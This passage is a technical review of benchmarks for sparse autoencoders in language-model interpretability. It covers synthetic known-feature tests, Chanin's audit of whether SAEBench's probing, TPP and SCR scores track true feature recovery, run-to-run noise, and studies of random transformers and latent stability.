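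But the experiment can't rule out a false linear hypothesis as a cause of failures on language models, since the hypothesis was true in all of the data. The SAEs' failures on synthetic data must have some other cause, and their failures on language models may come from that cause, from nonlinear features, or from both. To find out how much nonlinear features matter, researchers would need to vary the linearity of the synthetic features, or improve SAEs until they recover linear features almost perfectly and see what still goes wrong on real activations.

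It's also debatable whether the conditions were ideal. SAEs with 4,096 latents can't have a separate latent for each of 16,384 features, and mixing features that often occur together in one latent can reduce their squared error. For example, if "leash" has no latent but often occurs with "dog", tilting the dog latent towards "leash" lowers the average error. An imperfect score could therefore come from the shortage of latents rather than a flaw in the method.

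Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the shortage of latents is realistic. They believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, and that a good method should recover clean features anyway. Building this shortage into a benchmark is reasonable, although nobody knows how many features a language model has. But it weakens their description of the benchmark as a "best-case scenario for SAEs", because the benchmark no longer tests SAEs when all of their assumptions hold.

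In a comment on his post, Chanin reports giving a decoder with 4,096 latents the true feature activations, so that it had to learn only the directions. It reached an MCC of about 0.87. By this estimate, having too few latents under the usual training loss accounts for 0.13 of the 0.21 by which the Matryoshka SAE falls short of a perfect MCC. The effect on F1 is smaller, since the improved SAE reached an F1 of 0.97 with the same number of latents.

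Another way to meet the objection is to give the SAE 16,384 latents. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), including Chanin, did this in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. They compared ordinary SAEs with BeFOND, their own method, which has no encoder and works out which latents are active over several steps. BeFOND had the best MCC and F1, including for the rarest quarter of the features. The ordinary SAEs therefore fell short even with a latent for every feature.

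Vafaii and colleagues trace the problem partly to rare features. A feature that fires on 0.05% of samples contributes to the average gradient 800 times less often than one that fires on 40%, so its direction takes longer to learn. Their learning rule is designed to compensate for this. They also prove that when feature directions overlap, an encoder that computes each latent from a single projection generally can't give the exact probability that the feature is present. For example, a projection onto the "dog" direction may be large because an overlapping feature is present, and the projection alone isn't enough to tell. This limitation seems to matter little in SynthSAEBench, because the logistic probes share it and still reach 0.974.

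### The resemblances to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the benchmark's realism with results that also occur in SAEs trained on language models. There are five:

- Matryoshka SAEs recover features well despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- Supervised probes beat SAEs.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well.

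The trade-off between precision and recall provides almost no evidence, because nearly any detector that fires more often catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. Probes trained on labels would also beat an unsupervised method on most data. JumpReLU and BatchTopK compute much the same function once BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold after training, so their similar scores reflect the SAEs more than the data.

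The two results about reconstruction and recovery are better evidence, since the rankings could easily have been different. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the language-model results when they built the benchmark, and they included a hierarchy because SAEs were known to struggle with it. Matryoshka SAEs were designed for that problem. The comparison also depends on the reliability of the tests on language models, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found two of SAEBench's metrics unreliable. The resemblances make it plausible that some of the same mechanisms operate in both settings, but they don't establish that a better score on SynthSAEBench means a better SAE for a language model.

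A more direct test of transfer is to improve an SAE on the benchmark and then try it on a language model. The results for Claude's improvements were discouraging. At the strength that worked on SynthSAEBench, the multi-step encoder seemed to break on language models, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. He suspects that Claude adapted the SAE too closely to this one synthetic dataset.

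On activations from Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND with 524,288 latents scored 0.827 on causal editing, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK, and 78.9% on single-latent probing, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. It also outscored published SAEs trained on 160 times as much text. The advantage was smaller when the probe could use five latents.

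## Using known features to check the metrics themselves

BeFOND's lead on Gemma-2-2B is based on scores for probing and causal editing, which nobody can compare with a language model's true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin tested scores of this kind on synthetic data. While earlier studies used known features to judge SAEs, Chanin computed the quality of a set of SAEs from known features, then checked whether SAEBench's scores ranked them correctly.

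Chanin is also a co-author of SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues credit him with helping to implement its test for feature absorption. He left that test out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific fault and doesn't measure overall quality.

### Three scores

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a property of a text, such as its language. The researcher picks the k latents most informative about the property, trains a simple classifier on them, and records its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with a small k means the SAE has concentrated the property in a few latents. The default version uses 5 datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes the classifier more carefully.

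Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether an SAE represents related concepts with separate latents. The researcher trains one classifier for each of four professions, finds the N latents whose removal most reduces one classifier's accuracy, and removes them. TPP is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the nurse classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, TPP is 0.15.

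Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on misleading data. For example, it might be trained to recognize a profession from texts in which everyone in that profession is male and everyone else is female, so it can succeed by detecting gender. The researcher removes the N latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced texts. If the removal raises its accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90%, the removal has closed half of the gap, so SCR is 0.5.

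### Rebuilding the tests with known features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using the same five types as he and Garriga-Alonso had, at seven L0 levels each. He assumed that each SAE's 4,096 latents would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He calls these features "in-sae" and the other 12,288 "out-of-sae".

In his versions of the tests, synthetic features take the place of human concepts:

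- For sparse probing, he wrote 92 yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 1,347 is active. Some questions combine two or three features, because a concept like "the letter L" might correspond to separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter.
- For TPP, he used 60 groups of four sibling features, half of them out-of-sae.
- For SCR, he used 9 to 12 pairs of targets from different trees, so that both could be active in the same sample.

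The out-of-sae tasks serve as a negative control because they test features that the SAE doesn't represent, so scores on them shouldn't track the SAE's quality. SCR has no such control because rare features are almost never active together.

Chanin compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of SAEs and D is the difference between an SAE's two ranks. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If four SAEs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by true quality and 2, 1, 4, 3 by a score, every D² is 1, so ρ is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

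### Which scores followed true quality

The table shows correlations among the trained SAEs. The second column gives the number of latents that the classifier uses or the researcher removes.

| Test | Latents | ρ with MCC | ρ with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single in-sae features | 4 | +0.76 | +0.46 |
| Sparse probing, single in-sae features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, in-sae combinations | 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
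| Sparse probing, single out-of-sae features | 16 | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| TPP, in-sae | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, in-sae | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, out-of-sae | 10 | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| TPP, out-of-sae | 500 | +0.71 | +0.25 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 35 independent SAEs, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±0.33 about one time in 20. At some settings, apparently including TPP with 500 latents, Chanin evaluated only 15 of the SAEs, which raises that threshold to about ±0.52.

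Sparse probing did best. It correlated more strongly with MCC than with F1, even though MCC depends only on the decoder's directions and probing uses only the encoder. Chanin attributes this to the classifier setting its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often lowers F1 but has little effect on probing accuracy. However, probing accuracy saturates. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single in-sae features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This probably explains why the correlation was higher with 4 latents.

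Chanin counts a score as successful if it follows either MCC or F1. TPP with the usual 10 latents follows neither, and its correlation with F1 is strongly negative. With 500 latents it meets this criterion, but a score that simply rose with L0 could show the same pattern, because in most of these SAE types a higher L0 lowers F1 while MCC rises slightly or stays level. TPP also followed MCC more closely on the out-of-sae features, where it shouldn't follow MCC at all.

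SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but its correlation with MCC is already −0.31 with 50. With 500, better SAEs tend to get worse SCR scores.

### A perfect SAE with a mediocre score

Chanin also built an oracle, whose decoder contains the 4,096 most common true directions and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. Its MCC and F1 are both 1. With 10 latents removed, it still scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

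One possible reason is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. When the misleading property is a single feature, the oracle has one latent for it, so removing ten latents also deletes nine other features, some of which the classifier may need. A worse SAE may spread the property over several latents, so that removing ten of them helps. Removing 500 latents would also be more likely to erase the target feature completely in a good SAE than in one that spreads it across latents, which would fit the negative correlation at 500.

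SCR is also sensitive to how many examples the classifier processes at a time during training. In one set of tasks, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.79 with 16 examples at a time and 0.54 with 64.

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the synthetic model, training five SAEs on each, to see whether the results depend on the generator's settings. SCR's correlation with MCC at 10 latents was +0.90 when strengths were more variable, +0.30 when features were half as frequent, and −0.10 when they were 1.5 times as frequent. He takes this variation as evidence that SCR is fragile, but five SAEs are very few. Swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking of five lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9, and larger changes can easily occur by chance.

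The variants also weaken the negative control. When features were active more often or varied more in strength, probing on single out-of-sae features correlated with MCC at about 0.7. Chanin thinks in-sae latents can carry indirect information about other features that are active often enough. TPP's correlation with MCC on out-of-sae features is therefore less suspicious than it first appears.

### SAEs that Chanin damaged on purpose

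The set also included three damaged versions of one JumpReLU SAE. Two had random weights, and Chanin adjusted the thresholds of one of them to restore the original L0. In the third, he shuffled the decoder, so each latent fired on the right samples but had another latent's direction. Even with these and the oracle included, TPP's correlation with MCC at 10 latents on in-sae features was only 0.18.

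He then damaged an SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two of these ways and ran six SAEBench tests on it:

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

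The first three tests use only the encoder, so shuffling the decoder doesn't change their scores. A good score on these tests shows that latents fire at useful times, but it isn't direct evidence about the latents' directions. The random SAE also reached 74% in probing, which someone could mistake for a weak but meaningful result.

SCR and RAVEL clearly detected both kinds of damage. Chanin says TPP did too, but the original SAE scored 0.046 with a spread of 0.029 over three runs, so the difference from 0.004 is not very reliable. SCR can apparently distinguish a working SAE from a ruined one, even though it ranks working SAEs badly.

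MCC has a similar limitation. It compares only the sets of directions, so it doesn't change when the directions are shuffled among the latents. F1 would reveal the damage because it also depends on when each latent fires, which is a reason to report both metrics.

### Two checks on a real model

Chanin first measured how much each score varies between runs of the same test. He took an SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models, and ran each test five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 23% of the mean for TPP with 50 latents and 0.2% for sae-probes with 5 latents.

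TPP's percentage variation somewhat overstates how noisy it is, because its average score was only 0.094. Its standard deviation of 0.021 is about the same as SCR's at 500 latents, where SCR's variation is 6.2%. TPP was also less noisy on other models, with variation of 7.3% for an SAE on GPT-2 small and 5.7% for one on Llama 3.1 8B.

From the standard deviation s, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is reliable:

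minimum difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 is needed because both scores vary, and 2.78 comes from the t-distribution because s was estimated from only five runs. The result is 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents, almost as large as the score. For probing with a single latent, it is 0.035 in the default version and 0.004 in sae-probes. A lead of 1.5 percentage points, like BeFOND's over Matryoshka SAEs, would therefore be smaller than the noise in a single run of the default version but well above the noise in a single run of sae-probes.

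The second check followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 50 or more latents, TPP and SCR both fell during training for all four SAEs. At 500 latents, TPP fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens, while its standard deviation between repeated runs on the Gemma Scope SAE was 0.010. Reconstruction, probing and automated explanation scores rose. With 10 latents, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs and TPP rose for all of them.

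Those four SAEs differed a lot. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, training each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants reliably. Four of the seven were related to reconstruction, two came from sae-probes and one came from RAVEL. For SCR and TPP with 10 latents, each starting point produced a different winner. Three winners picked at random would all differ 38% of the time, but a researcher who trained each variant once would still have reported one variant as the best.

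### Why the two kinds of check support each other

The synthetic test compares scores with true quality, but a score that fails there might still work on real activations. The checks on Gemma use real activations, but nobody knows which SAE is better. Repeatability doesn't show that a score is accurate, since a score that gave every SAE a 5 would be perfectly repeatable. A score that declines during training is faulty only if training makes SAEs better at finding features. It probably does, but this isn't certain, because training directly improves reconstruction, and an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions.

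Both kinds of check suggest that SCR with 500 latents is a flawed metric. A single flaw in the score is the simpler explanation for both results, because defending the score requires assuming both that unrealistic data caused the negative correlation and that the SAEs on Gemma really got worse as they trained.

The agreement is less complete for the other settings. TPP with 500 latents correlated positively with MCC but fell during training, while TPP with 10 latents rose during training but was unrelated to MCC. SCR with 10 latents did fairly well on the synthetic data and badly for two SAEs on Gemma. Chanin advises against using either score at all. This is sensible for someone choosing a test, since sae-probes is available, but the evidence is strongest against SCR with many latents removed.

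One could connect the two kinds of check by saving SAEs at several points during training on SynthSAEBench. If MCC and F1 rose while TPP fell, the decline would come from a fault in TPP. This would take little compute, since SAEs train quickly on synthetic data.

### Scores that need text or a working model

Automated explanation scores need text. One language model reads passages on which a latent fires and describes what they have in common, and another uses the description to predict where else the latent will fire. A synthetic feature is only a direction with a number, so it has no passages to describe. RAVEL, a causal editing test, needs a working model whose answers the researcher can try to change, and synthetic activations don't come with one.

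*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested explanation scores using language models that had learned nothing as a substitute for known features. A good score on these models couldn't be due to learned computation. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

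They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they replaced all but the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also used the models' original random starting weights. As a negative control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

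For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. The same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks fit the description. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect judgment. The randomized models scored much closer to the trained ones than to the control. For the largest model, the researchers also list the scores of a few randomly chosen latents. The ten listed from layers 0 to 16 average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the randomized one with its original embeddings and 0.51 for the control. Ten latents are too few to tell whether the trained model really scores higher than the randomized one.

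Latents for single words probably account for most of this. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word, and such a latent is easy to describe. The best of the ten latents from the randomized model fired almost only on the word "record" and scored 0.969. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, but in randomized models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still scored well.

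They also passed Conjecture's synthetic data through a small random network. SAEs could represent the original data much more sparsely than normally distributed data with the same mean and standard deviation, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through the network. Random layers may therefore make activations look sparse whether or not the input consisted of sparse features.

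The first version of the paper suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The current version claims only that high average explanation scores don't prove that an SAE has found learned computations. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the researchers found differences between trained and random models when they looked at the spread over tokens.

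Korznikov and colleagues later used random SAEs on trained models, and explanation scores again stayed high. But Chanin's fully random SAE on Gemma lost about 0.1 on this score, so the score is sensitive to at least some kinds of randomness.

Other methods can pass the random-model test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in the entries of activation vectors, without an SAE. Its detection score, where guessing gives 0.5, was 0.801 for a trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 0.608 for a random one. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.844 and 0.679. Part of the random models' score comes from similarities between token embeddings, which survive random layers. Heap and colleagues used a different score, so these results don't contradict theirs.

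In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) cite Heap and colleagues' finding as a reason to check whether latents reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Latents that almost always reappeared had better explanation scores than those that almost never did, and removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions more. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned parts of words more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%).

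However, a latent can fail to reappear even when it helps represent real features. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic activations in which some true features shared a small number of dimensions. The SAEs repeatedly found the right group of dimensions but split it into different latents each time. A check based on single latents would have rejected these latents, even though the activations were built with the features they represented.
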